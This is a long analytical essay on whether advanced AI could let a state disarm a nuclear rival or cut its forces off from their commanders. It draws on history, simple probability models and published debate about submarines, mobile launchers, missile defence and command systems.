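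These figures show what each kind of actor did with the means it had. Few terrorists have had a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, so their low death toll may reflect weakness more than restraint, and AI could make them more capable. The figures are better evidence about states, which had the means and used them. But most of the victims Rummel counted lived under the governments that killed them, so his total supports Amodei's fear of unchecked power at home more directly than the fear of a disarming strike on a nuclear rival.

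### Whether states would still be deterred

An obvious objection is that states usually commit their worst violence against people who cannot hit back. Against nuclear-armed rivals they have been far more careful, because they have cities to lose. A simple calculation shows how strong this restraint is. Let *p* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that a disarming strike will work, *G* the gain if it does, and *L* the loss from retaliation if it does not. Attacking looks better than doing nothing only if

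*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means that *p* must be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If retaliation would be 100 times as bad as victory would be good, the attacker must be more than 99 per cent sure of success. (A terrorist group may have almost nothing to lose, but it also has almost nothing to gain by disabling a deterrent.)

The reply is that retaliation restrains a state only while retaliation remains possible. If AI convinced a government that it could find every enemy missile, its confidence in a successful first strike, *p*, might pass 99 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a state with truly effective missile defence could also strike first without fear, even if some enemy weapons survived. In the example, a defence that cut the loss from 100 to 10 would reduce the required confidence to about 91 per cent.

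Fearon doubts that a sensible government could ever be so confident. A disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, so he does not see how even a very capable AI could give a reliable figure for *p*. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and is more concerned that two governments in a severe crisis might each come to fear that the other is about to attack. This is a strong argument about what leaders ought to believe, but it is less reassuring about a leader who believes an overconfident general or computer model.

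Two other restraints would remain even if the victim lost its deterrent. A state that disarmed one nuclear rival would still face the others, some of which might be the victim's allies and all of which would wonder whether they were next. Leaders may also refuse to attack for moral or political reasons, as American leaders did when only they had the bomb. But they had also just used it twice against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

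### Striking before a rival pulls ahead

The calculation so far assumes that a government can safely do nothing. Now suppose its leaders see an even chance that a rival will soon dominate them, and consider this half as bad as nuclear retaliation. On the same scale, where retaliation is a loss of 100 and victory a gain of 1, waiting has an expected loss of 25. A strike then looks better than waiting once *p* exceeds about 74 per cent, instead of 99. Leaders with no wish for conquest might therefore still strike if they are frightened enough of what their rival will do later.

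A preventive attack aims to weaken an adversary before an expected conflict or to remove a future threat. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller focuses on this route to war because he considers it the most closely linked to governments' decisions about AI. Such an attack could target data centres, chip factories or researchers, using methods that range from missiles to covert sabotage. He argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it really is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the danger is greatest when the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage to dominate the others.

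RAND has some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage from AGI affects decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government after a breakthrough in AI. Those who thought that AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real leaders might be more cautious, because participants in an exercise risk nothing. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nonetheless treats the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a security risk, because it drives states into an all-out race.

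Hendrycks and his co-authors offer two historical examples of the temptation. One is the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but this oversimplifies his position. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines more than a dozen public statements that Russell made between 1945 and 1948 and finds none that called for an unconditional attack. Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy or joined a world government. In December 1947 he said he was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce". *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz) likewise describes the policy as a threat meant to prevent war.

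But a threat of this kind can lead to the war it is meant to avoid. In a private letter of May 1948, Russell still supported the policy and wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," according to The Spectator (1996). The proposal depended on the Soviet Union having no atomic bomb. Russell expected a war to be short if it was fought before the Soviets had one, but catastrophic if it came later. Perkins notes that after the Soviet test in 1949, nobody could reasonably expect an easy victory.

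The other example is American policy towards China in the early 1960s. According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending covert paramilitary teams to destroy them. American officials also discussed military action with Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) includes a recollection that Kennedy spoke of having an "anonymous airplane" take out the facilities. Officials did not necessarily expect China to use a bomb aggressively. A State Department study of October 1963 described the bomb's value as a deterrent against attacks on Chinese territory (National Security Archive, 2001), and a deterrent would make any later American attack more dangerous.

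The discussions continued under President Johnson. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, the Los Angeles Times reports in *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options that included nuclear weapons, and American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it was not interested. A State Department study in April 1964 argued against an attack, and on 15 September Johnson's senior advisers provisionally ruled out an unprovoked strike. Bundy recorded the decision in a memorandum, which Burr reproduces in *The United States, China, and the Bomb*. China tested its first bomb a month later.

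The United States did not attack China in 1964, although China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Nor had it attacked the Soviet Union during the four years of American nuclear monopoly. So states can show restraint even when their target cannot retaliate in kind. But in 1964 the United States was deciding whether to tolerate one more nuclear power, which it could still deter. A government that expected a rival to gain a strategic monopoly would face permanent subordination, and it might take much greater risks to prevent that.

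Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, a preventive attack would destroy the research they hoped to copy.

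## Whether AI could find and destroy a nuclear force

Much of the argument that states are the greatest danger depends on one state being able to disarm another. AI could help an attacker find the other side's nuclear weapons, but the attacker would still need satellites, missiles and interceptors, which have to be built.

### How complete an attack would have to be

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker will probably face retaliation. If the chance of destroying each launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all drops to 0.6 per cent.

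| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

A government that fears retaliation enough to insist on a 99 per cent chance of complete success would need a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, or one failure in 10,000 attempts. A government that believes in damage limitation might settle for less.

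Smaller forces are more vulnerable. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of sinking each submarine would have a 77 per cent chance of sinking all five if five were at sea, but a 95 per cent chance of destroying the whole force at sea if there were only one. The United Kingdom may have only one on patrol.

The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' is also doubtful. A country's launchers may all be the same model, hidden under the same kind of netting and operated by crews who learned the same routines. An AI system that learned to recognise one of them might recognise them all. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that such a shared weakness exists. If it does, the attacker has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and if it doesn't, only a 50 per cent chance. The average chance per launcher is still about 95 per cent, but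 the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Those odds are far better, but even perfect weapons could not raise the attacker's chance of complete success above 90 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the weakness isn't there, and then about 50 launchers survive. This is one reason to keep several kinds of nuclear force. If an attacker needed a separate breakthrough against launchers, submarines and silos, and was 90 per cent sure of each, it could be only 73 per cent sure of all three.

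### Submarines

Sound is almost the only signal that travels far underwater. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that only low-frequency sound covers long distances, that the ocean distorts it, and that growing ship traffic is making the background noise louder. Modern submarines add very little to that noise because their propellers, hull coatings and machinery are designed to be quiet.

AI might help find submarines by combining many faint clues. Sonar could pick up a trace of noise, a magnetic detector the steel hull, and a radar satellite a slight wake on the surface. None of these would be convincing alone, but software that analyzed them together with intercepted messages and data from underwater drones might detect a submarine that human analysts would miss.

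Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the main obstacle to tracking submarines has been money (AI Frontiers, June 2026). A large constellation of radar satellites could watch the whole ocean through cloud and darkness, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of one in 2028. Other satellites could measure depth with pulses of light and detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Both kinds would give only occasional sightings, so the attacker would still need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

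Sanchez disagrees about the physics, and finds that only one of the technologies in the debate over "transparent oceans" can improve detection, and only gradually. That technology is the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal. If Sanchez is right, Pimpale's satellites would not find submarines however much was spent on them. Pimpale's evidence is that satellites can detect submarine wakes "in certain conditions", which does not show that they could track every submarine at once.

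Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution told Newsweek that physics limits underwater drones' range, speed and ability to communicate (O'Connor, 2026, *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*). Boeing's Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), by Jones and David Victor, concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

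Others expect submarines to find it harder to hide. An article from City St George's, a university in London, predicts that new sensors and networks of machines that can search continuously will make even the quietest submarines easier to find. China is already building some of the hardware. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes a five-layer network, from the seabed to space, intended to cover the western Pacific and later other seas. Horowitz (2026) warned a US congressional commission in March 2026 that Chinese underwater drones could become a growing problem for the US Navy, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. But a submarine that carries nuclear missiles doesn't need to enter the strait. It can wait in the open ocean, or close to home behind its own navy's sensors, as Russian and Chinese submarines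 generally do.

The Cold War gives reason to doubt that submarines can always stay hidden. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's longer version of the AI Frontiers argument, says the Americans could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines. Winter-Levy accepts that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but thinks the American advantage was never large enough for a disarming strike.

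A navy can cheaply make its submarines harder to find by jamming sensors, sabotaging those in disputed waters, or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that considers many such countermeasures and concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

After finding a submarine, an attacker would still have to destroy it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, points out that an attacker who knew only roughly where the submarine was would have to strike large areas of ocean with nuclear warheads. China could spare far fewer warheads for this than the United States.

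All these forecasts depend on how fast military science advances. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario, as an illustration rather than a prediction, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, sensors would be fifty years ahead of what planners expected at the end of its service life. Faster research could make submarines quieter too, but a navy can't easily rebuild the ones it already has. So even if Sanchez is right about today's physics, the forecast for "the coming decades" may be wrong.

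### Mobile launchers

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise peacetime attack is the most feasible kind. If the defender had raised its alert level, the launchers would have left their garrisons and the attacker would have to find them.

AI is well suited to that search. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China displays its launchers in parades, so the United States also has plenty of pictures that engineers could use to train a model to recognise them.

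Speed matters because launchers move. An hour after a satellite last detected it, a hypothetical launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area would be only about 35 square kilometres. In most public studies, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so better tracking lets it cover more launchers with the same arsenal. But it would need enough satellites to detect each launcher every few minutes, and enough warheads to cover the area each launcher could have reached since.

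The defender's countermeasures are mostly simple. Lalwani drew on a paper by the physicist Thomas MacDonald that suggests covering roads with netting and building decoy vehicles. Crews could also drive faster; in the example above, doubling their speed makes the search area four times larger. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites themselves, although that would be a serious provocation.

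Decoys can help the defender a great deal without advanced technology. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among 400 decoys that the attacker can't tell from the real ones, and the attacker can hit 250 vehicles. Even if every shot destroys its target, the attacker will miss about half of the launchers. To destroy them all, it would need either twice as many warheads or an AI system that recognises decoys. RAND researcher Edward Geist has suggested that the defender could use AI too, to design better deceptions.

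These measures can be dangerous in other ways. A large truck carrying a nuclear missile is more likely to crash if its crew is driving fast at night, and Winter-Levy worries about accidents of this kind.

### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so AI would help little with finding them. It would instead make attacks more accurate and less expensive. Pimpale says a weapon must hit a hardened silo almost directly and should ideally be nuclear. The attacker also has to hit the silos first, because missiles in silos can launch faster than any others.

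According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that the new and very accurate MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, though only under generous assumptions. Accurate missiles therefore threatened silos long before modern AI. The Soviet missiles were protected by the possibility that Soviet leaders would fire them before the American warheads landed, a policy called launch on warning.

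Pimpale thinks an attacker could now strike before the defender can act on that warning. Missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. This danger is serious, but it also has little to do with AI.

More accurate missiles could also make leaders more willing to attack. Cold War missiles often missed by so much that they needed very large warheads, and the fallout from an attack on silos would have killed millions of people. Pimpale cites work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on modern accuracy and argues that missiles accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads. The death toll might then be in the tens of thousands, which leaders might accept. But a leader who expected even one missile in reply would also have to consider the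 deaths at home.

A state worried about its silos can build more of them, and an attacker would then need at least one more accurate warhead for each new silo. The state can also prepare to launch even faster, which costs almost nothing but leaves less time to notice a false alarm.

### Bombers and Ukraine's attack of June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones, showing how exposed bombers are on the ground. Ukrainian agents hid the drones in cargo trucks near the bases and launched them remotely through Russia's mobile phone network, according to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by the former American arms-control official Rose Gottemoeller. The essay quotes an analyst who priced the drones at $500 each and the bombers at tens of millions of dollars each.

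Ukraine claimed more damage than other sources have confirmed. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* states that the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them beyond repair. Open-source analysts at Tochnyi found satellite evidence for the loss of 11 bombers (seven Tu-95s and four Tu-22M3s). The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* also counts 11 bombers among about a dozen aircraft destroyed. NATO estimated that 10 to 13 aircraft were destroyed, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* found 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage.

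AI seems to have played a supporting role. The Security Service of Ukraine says its system for controlling the drones combined AI with other methods. But these were first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and nobody needed AI to find the bombers because they were visible in satellite photographs.

For the same reason, we can learn little about submarines from the attack. A small explosive can ruin a parked bomber, which is large, thin-skinned and in a known place, whereas a submarine on patrol is in an unknown place under hundreds of feet of water. The attack did not hit Russia's submarines, silos or mobile launchers, so Russia could still have destroyed any country that attacked it with nuclear weapons.

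Even against bombers, Ukraine's plan did not work everywhere. Ukraine targeted five bases, but the explosives meant for one of them, Ukrainka, went off on the way there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Reaching four of the five bases was a major success for Ukraine, but in a disarming strike, the bombers at the fifth could have taken off with nuclear weapons.

Gottemoeller argues instead, in Foreign Affairs, that nuclear deterrence is not working. Russia had said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, yet it replied to Ukraine's attack with 400 drones and 40 missiles against Kyiv, none of them nuclear. Gottemoeller recommends cheap air defences around nuclear bases, which is sensible, but the broader claim about deterrence goes too far, because Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had less to lose than most countries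 would. Gottemoeller also accepts that fear of escalation still keeps Russia and NATO from fighting each other directly.

### Missile defence

An attacker with a good missile defence could miss some launchers and still escape retaliation. In the example of 100 launchers, a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one left almost no chance of destroying them all. If each surviving launcher then fires one warhead and the defence stops 80 per cent of them, an average of one warhead gets through. The chance that none gets through is again about 37 per cent. Pimpale considers missile defence to be what makes the scheme viable.

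Present missile defences are far too weak. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. At that rate, they would stop about 24 of the 200 warheads that one submarine can carry.

AI could predict a missile's path more accurately, tell warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. Pimpale also expects AI to make interceptors cheap enough that a superpower could afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The essay in AI Frontiers uses an invented example to show why the price matters. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage because the defender must spend ten times as much. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the advantage passes to the defender.

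Interceptors in orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most of them are far from a missile's launch site. Lower prices only partly solve this problem. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times more for a faster modern one. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could stop about 60 slow missiles fired together from one area. That might be enough against North Korea, but Russia and China have hundreds of missiles and could launch many at once.

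A rival can also mislead the AI. A model must learn from observations of real decoys to recognise them, and Winter-Levy suggested to 80,000 Hours that states could stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors.

Even a perfect defence against missiles would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's territory before a war. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, mention that a weaker state might also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which could ruin the climate for everyone if the stockpile were large enough. Missile defences could not prevent this, but carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so a rival might not believe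 it.

### Where the two sides part

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligent AI would find a rival's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib reply that this might happen but is far from obvious. Nuclear weapons are primitive by today's standards, and the first ones contained no computers. They are also not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. Goldstein and Salib think the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine that it can do anything.

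Simplicity is a good defence against hackers, but it does not protect a launcher from a missile. Against missiles, Goldstein and Salib, like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, rely on the difficulty of finding the whole nuclear force.

Pimpale attributes this difficulty to cost, and argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. The leading state could then pay for satellites, precise missiles and interceptors all at once, while its rival still paid the old prices.

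The tenfold figure rests partly on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and finance, legal work and other office costs make up another 21 to 22 per cent. Pimpale expects AI to do most of this work. But even if AI did all of it for free, building and launching rockets would still cost the companies 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, they would also have to reduce manufacturing costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

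Pimpale responds that many parts are expensive because of the research and testing behind them, which AI could also make cheaper. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Military equipment also requires extra paperwork and staff with security clearances. A tenfold fall in cost is therefore possible, but it requires savings throughout the supply chain, and Pimpale concedes that engineers would at some point have to wait for physical experiments, however clever the AI was.

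The two sides also disagree about whether a rival could keep up. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome depends on whether AI progresses faster than the threatened state can adapt. If AI goes from below human level to far above it within months, dangerous gaps could open before anyone responds. Even then, Winter-Levy expects armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt what AI invents. Many countermeasures, such as nets and decoys, also need no advanced AI.

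Pimpale agrees that it is usually easier to preserve a second-strike capability than to remove one. An attacker with better AI might hope to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could think of the next. This is plausible when the countermeasures are software, but less so when the defender can build a few thousand plywood decoy trucks and the attacker needs a new generation of satellites to respond.

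Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to disarm a rival, but puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. A state seven months behind would get most of the same benefits soon afterwards, so the lead would have to grow. Pimpale says it might, because AI companies may stop leaking ideas to one another once governments treat those ideas as military secrets, and because better AI helps to build better AI.

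Surprise would also be hard to achieve. Pimpale's easiest case is an attack in peacetime, when the launchers are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. But the same plan needs a vast missile defence, and other countries would notice 100,000 interceptors being launched into orbit. A rival that guessed their purpose would disperse its launchers and send its submarines to sea, which would make the attack harder. Pimpale suggests disguising a space weapon as something harmless, such as an orbiting data centre. The disguise would have to fool foreign intelligence services for years, and its discovery might start the war early.

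Finally, the doubters ask whether any leader would trust the result. Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. Pimpale mostly leaves this question aside because the essays are about technical feasibility.

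The evidence so far favors the doubters on large arsenals. Pimpale's argument requires progress against several kinds of weapon at once, a much bigger lead than anyone now has, and a rival that responds slowly. It fails if any one of these is missing. The doubters' position would be considerably weaker if AI sped up military science tenfold, as in the OpenAI paper's scenario, and it is already weaker for countries with few weapons.

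### Who could attempt a disarming strike

A terrorist group could not use AI to find and destroy a nuclear force. If it stole the best AI model in the world, it might be able to work out where to look for a submarine, but it would have no satellites to search with and no weapon that could sink one. Lower costs would not change this. If AI cut the cost of the planned $3.5 trillion American missile defence by 90%, the system would still cost $350 billion, hundreds of times what Senate investigators thought Aum Shinrikyo was worth. A group might copy Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers and burn some aircraft on an airfield. That would be a disaster with dangerous consequences, but the country attacked would still have its nuclear deterrent.

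A small nuclear state would have little more chance of success. North Korea has roughly 60 warheads, too few for the 100 launchers in the example, and it lacks the satellites and interceptors for the rest of the task. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could plausibly try, and treats Russia only as a target because it has no significant AI industry. A small state might have a better chance against a neighbour with an equally small arsenal, especially if a great power shared satellite data with it.

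The United States or China could afford $350 billion over 20 years, or $17.5 billion a year, which is less than 2 per cent of American military spending in 2025. But each would still face the other's large arsenal and AI industry, and *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even winning the AI race would probably not enable the United States to disarm China. The same essay describes small nuclear powers as much more vulnerable, because defences can more easily stop the weapons they have left after a first strike. If AI does make disarming strikes possible, a great power could probably disarm North Korea years before it could disarm Russia, so North Korea's government would have reason to fear an attack much earlier than Russia's.

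## Whether AI could cut a nuclear force off from its commanders

An attacker that cannot find or destroy a country's missiles might still try to block the order to fire them. This takes far less hardware than a disarming strike, because the attacker mainly needs a way into the computers and radio links between leaders and launch crews. If a weak actor could ever disable a nuclear deterrent, it would probably do it this way. Goldstein and Salib say that nobody can hack the weapons directly, but they concede in Lawfare that advanced AI might be able to hack the systems that carry launch orders.

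### Warning, decision and orders

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes how the American command system would warn leaders of a nuclear attack, help them decide what to do, and carry their orders to the forces. Infrared satellites would probably detect a missile launch first, and ground radars would then have to confirm it. Officers would bring the president, the defence secretary and senior commanders into a series of secure conference calls. These leaders might have only minutes to decide. If the president ordered a strike, the Pentagon would send a short encrypted message, which launch crews would check against codes they already held.

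The system has to satisfy what Hays calls the "always/never rule". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. These demands conflict. A lock that needs a code makes a stolen weapon less dangerous, but a missing code could block a genuine order. A deputy with authority to launch makes retaliation more certain, but is one more person who could launch by mistake.

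American governments have at different times loosened and tightened control over their nuclear weapons. Guest notes for Rethink Priorities that President Eisenhower reportedly gave regional commanders authority to use nuclear weapons because he could not rely on staying in contact with them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers at times felt that they were losing control of the nuclear forces, and the scare hastened the spread of electronic locks on American weapons. A government could easily repeat Eisenhower's choice, because expecting to lose contact with its forces gives it a reason to delegate launch authority in advance. An AI system that merely seemed able to cut communications could therefore make an unauthorised launch more likely.

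### Why silence might not prevent retaliation

The United States sends a launch order by several routes at once, including satellites and several kinds of radio. Submarines can receive it underwater because very low frequency signals penetrate seawater, and the Navy keeps special aircraft that can transmit them. If the command centres on the ground stopped working, an officer aboard an airborne command post, with a staff of about 20, could direct nuclear operations. The same aircraft can send launch commands to missiles in silos.

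Spare links make it much harder to cut off a force, provided they are independent of one another. Suppose an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of blocking each of six such links. Its chance of blocking all six is 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶). Even with a 90 per cent chance against each link, it would block all six only about 53 per cent of the time. But if all six ran on the same software, and the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of disabling that software, it would have a 50 per cent chance of blocking all six.

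An attacker who cut every link between a British submarine and London would not cancel the prime minister's letter, which is already on board. The attacker also cannot know whether the letter orders retaliation. Guest counts the letters among the reasons to doubt that a cyberattack could disarm a nuclear state. But the letters put a heavy burden on the captain, who must tell a broken radio link from a destroyed country. Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry similar letters, so the spare communication routes matter more for them.

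The Soviet Union's Perimeter system dealt with the same problem differently. In Guest's preferred account, Soviet leaders would switch it on only when they feared an attack, and soldiers in a bunker would then decide from sensor data whether to launch. This was partly a safety measure, because leaders who knew that the bunker could retaliate for them had less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Sources disagree about whether Russia still operates Perimeter. If it does, an attacker who silenced Moscow would create the situation that Soviet engineers built the system to handle.

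Delaying orders is therefore a more realistic aim than blocking them permanently. An hour's delay could be disastrous for missiles in silos, which an enemy can destroy within half an hour. It would matter much less for a submarine, which can stay hidden until communications return.

The attacker would also struggle to know whether the attack had worked. A satellite can photograph a wrecked silo, but if a network goes silent, it might be broken, or its operators might have switched to a link the attacker never found. A government that fears retaliation must be almost certain of success before it strikes, and it is hard to see how it could be that sure about another country's secret communications.

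### Blinding the warning satellites

An attacker might instead target the warning system, hoping that leaders who cannot detect incoming missiles will not respond in time. But an attack on the warning system could itself provoke those leaders to launch.

After false alarms in 1979 and 1980, the US Department of Defense called for two independent sources of warning that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Without the satellites, American leaders would have weaker evidence and less time. They would also have to work out why the satellites had failed, and one possible cause would be a nuclear attack that had already begun.

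How alarming this is depends on what else is happening. Suppose leaders in a severe crisis put the chance of an imminent nuclear attack at 1 per cent. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that an enemy about to attack would blind the satellites, and a 5 per cent chance that the satellites would fail otherwise. If the satellites then go dark, the chance of an attack rises to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. On a quiet day, when the leaders had put the chance at 0.001 per cent, the same failure would raise it to only about 0.02 per cent, and they would probably assume a technical fault.

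A 15 per cent chance may be enough to frighten leaders who expect to lose their silo missiles within minutes. The United States deliberately does not reveal whether it would launch on warning, after the first explosions, or only once the attack was over. An attacker therefore cannot tell whether blinding the satellites would delay or hasten an American launch.

A conventional war could create the same danger. Hays notes that the main American satellites for nuclear orders mostly carry conventional military messages. An enemy would therefore have a conventional military reason to attack them, but American leaders might see the attack as a move against their nuclear forces. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional equipment "entanglement". Civilian uses complicate matters further. *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*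 (Shabbir, 2026) contrasts the isolated, highly classified systems of the 1960s with today's space systems, which often have civilian uses too.

General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, called the large warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets". The Pentagon is now adding many smaller ones in different orbits, which would be harder to blind at once. But the large satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and some of the new ones may not. Hays asks how much weight a president should give to data from uncertified satellites.

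### Old equipment and new software

Much of the American command system is old, which gives it some protection because analogue equipment from the Cold War is less exposed to some modern cyberattacks. According to Hays, the weak points are increasingly where old equipment meets new digital parts. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider (2026), argues more broadly that digital technology made nuclear forces more effective but may also have made them vulnerable to cyberattack.

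Keeping old equipment is not a lasting solution, because worn-out equipment can also fail to deliver an order. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, held a workshop with 30 specialists in AI and nuclear policy. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports their view that much of the American system is too outdated to run modern AI. They saw this as an opportunity to decide where AI belongs before anyone installs it.

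The workshop proposed, among other things, keeping AI agents physically separate from other networks so that the agents could not spread. Isolation would also hinder outside attackers, but it cannot be complete, because a warning system has to take in outside data, and new parts and software have to come from a supplier. It helps most in the equipment that handles launch orders, which needs much less outside data.

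### What AI would change

Accounts differ on how much command systems already use AI. The workshop's participants understood that parts of the American system used it, mainly for early warning and signal processing. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command system. This view carries some weight because Shanahan, a retired general, was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

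The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as AI. The workshop counted any program that follows rules written by people as "classic AI", including software that combines data from several command centres. Shanahan is mostly concerned with newer models that learn from data. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, although work continued on AI to protect the command system from cyberattack.

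AI could also make a nuclear force harder to cut off from its commanders. Guest asks whether AI hacking will favour attackers or defenders, since a state can use the same tools to find and repair flaws in its own systems. The state has an advantage because it can inspect its equipment openly, though it may take years to replace a faulty part. The workshop's participants thought AI might help to confirm who had sent a message and to keep forces working when communications failed.

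AI could also make warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. If leaders could quickly tell a fault from an attack, blinding a satellite would be less likely to cause panic.

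But the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that AI could also give an enemy more openings for cyberattacks, and that an enemy might corrupt the data a model learns from. Shanahan fears that even without an attack, a small mistake by one model could grow as other models build on it. One program might mistake a fuel truck for a missile launcher, a second might report unusual missile activity, and a third might advise commanders to raise the alert level.

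An alert's wording and appearance affect how officers interpret it. In a paper for the workshop, Jon Wolfsthal compared a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same picture, but the red box would make a tired officer much more likely to expect an attack. People also tend to trust machines over their own judgement, especially under time pressure.

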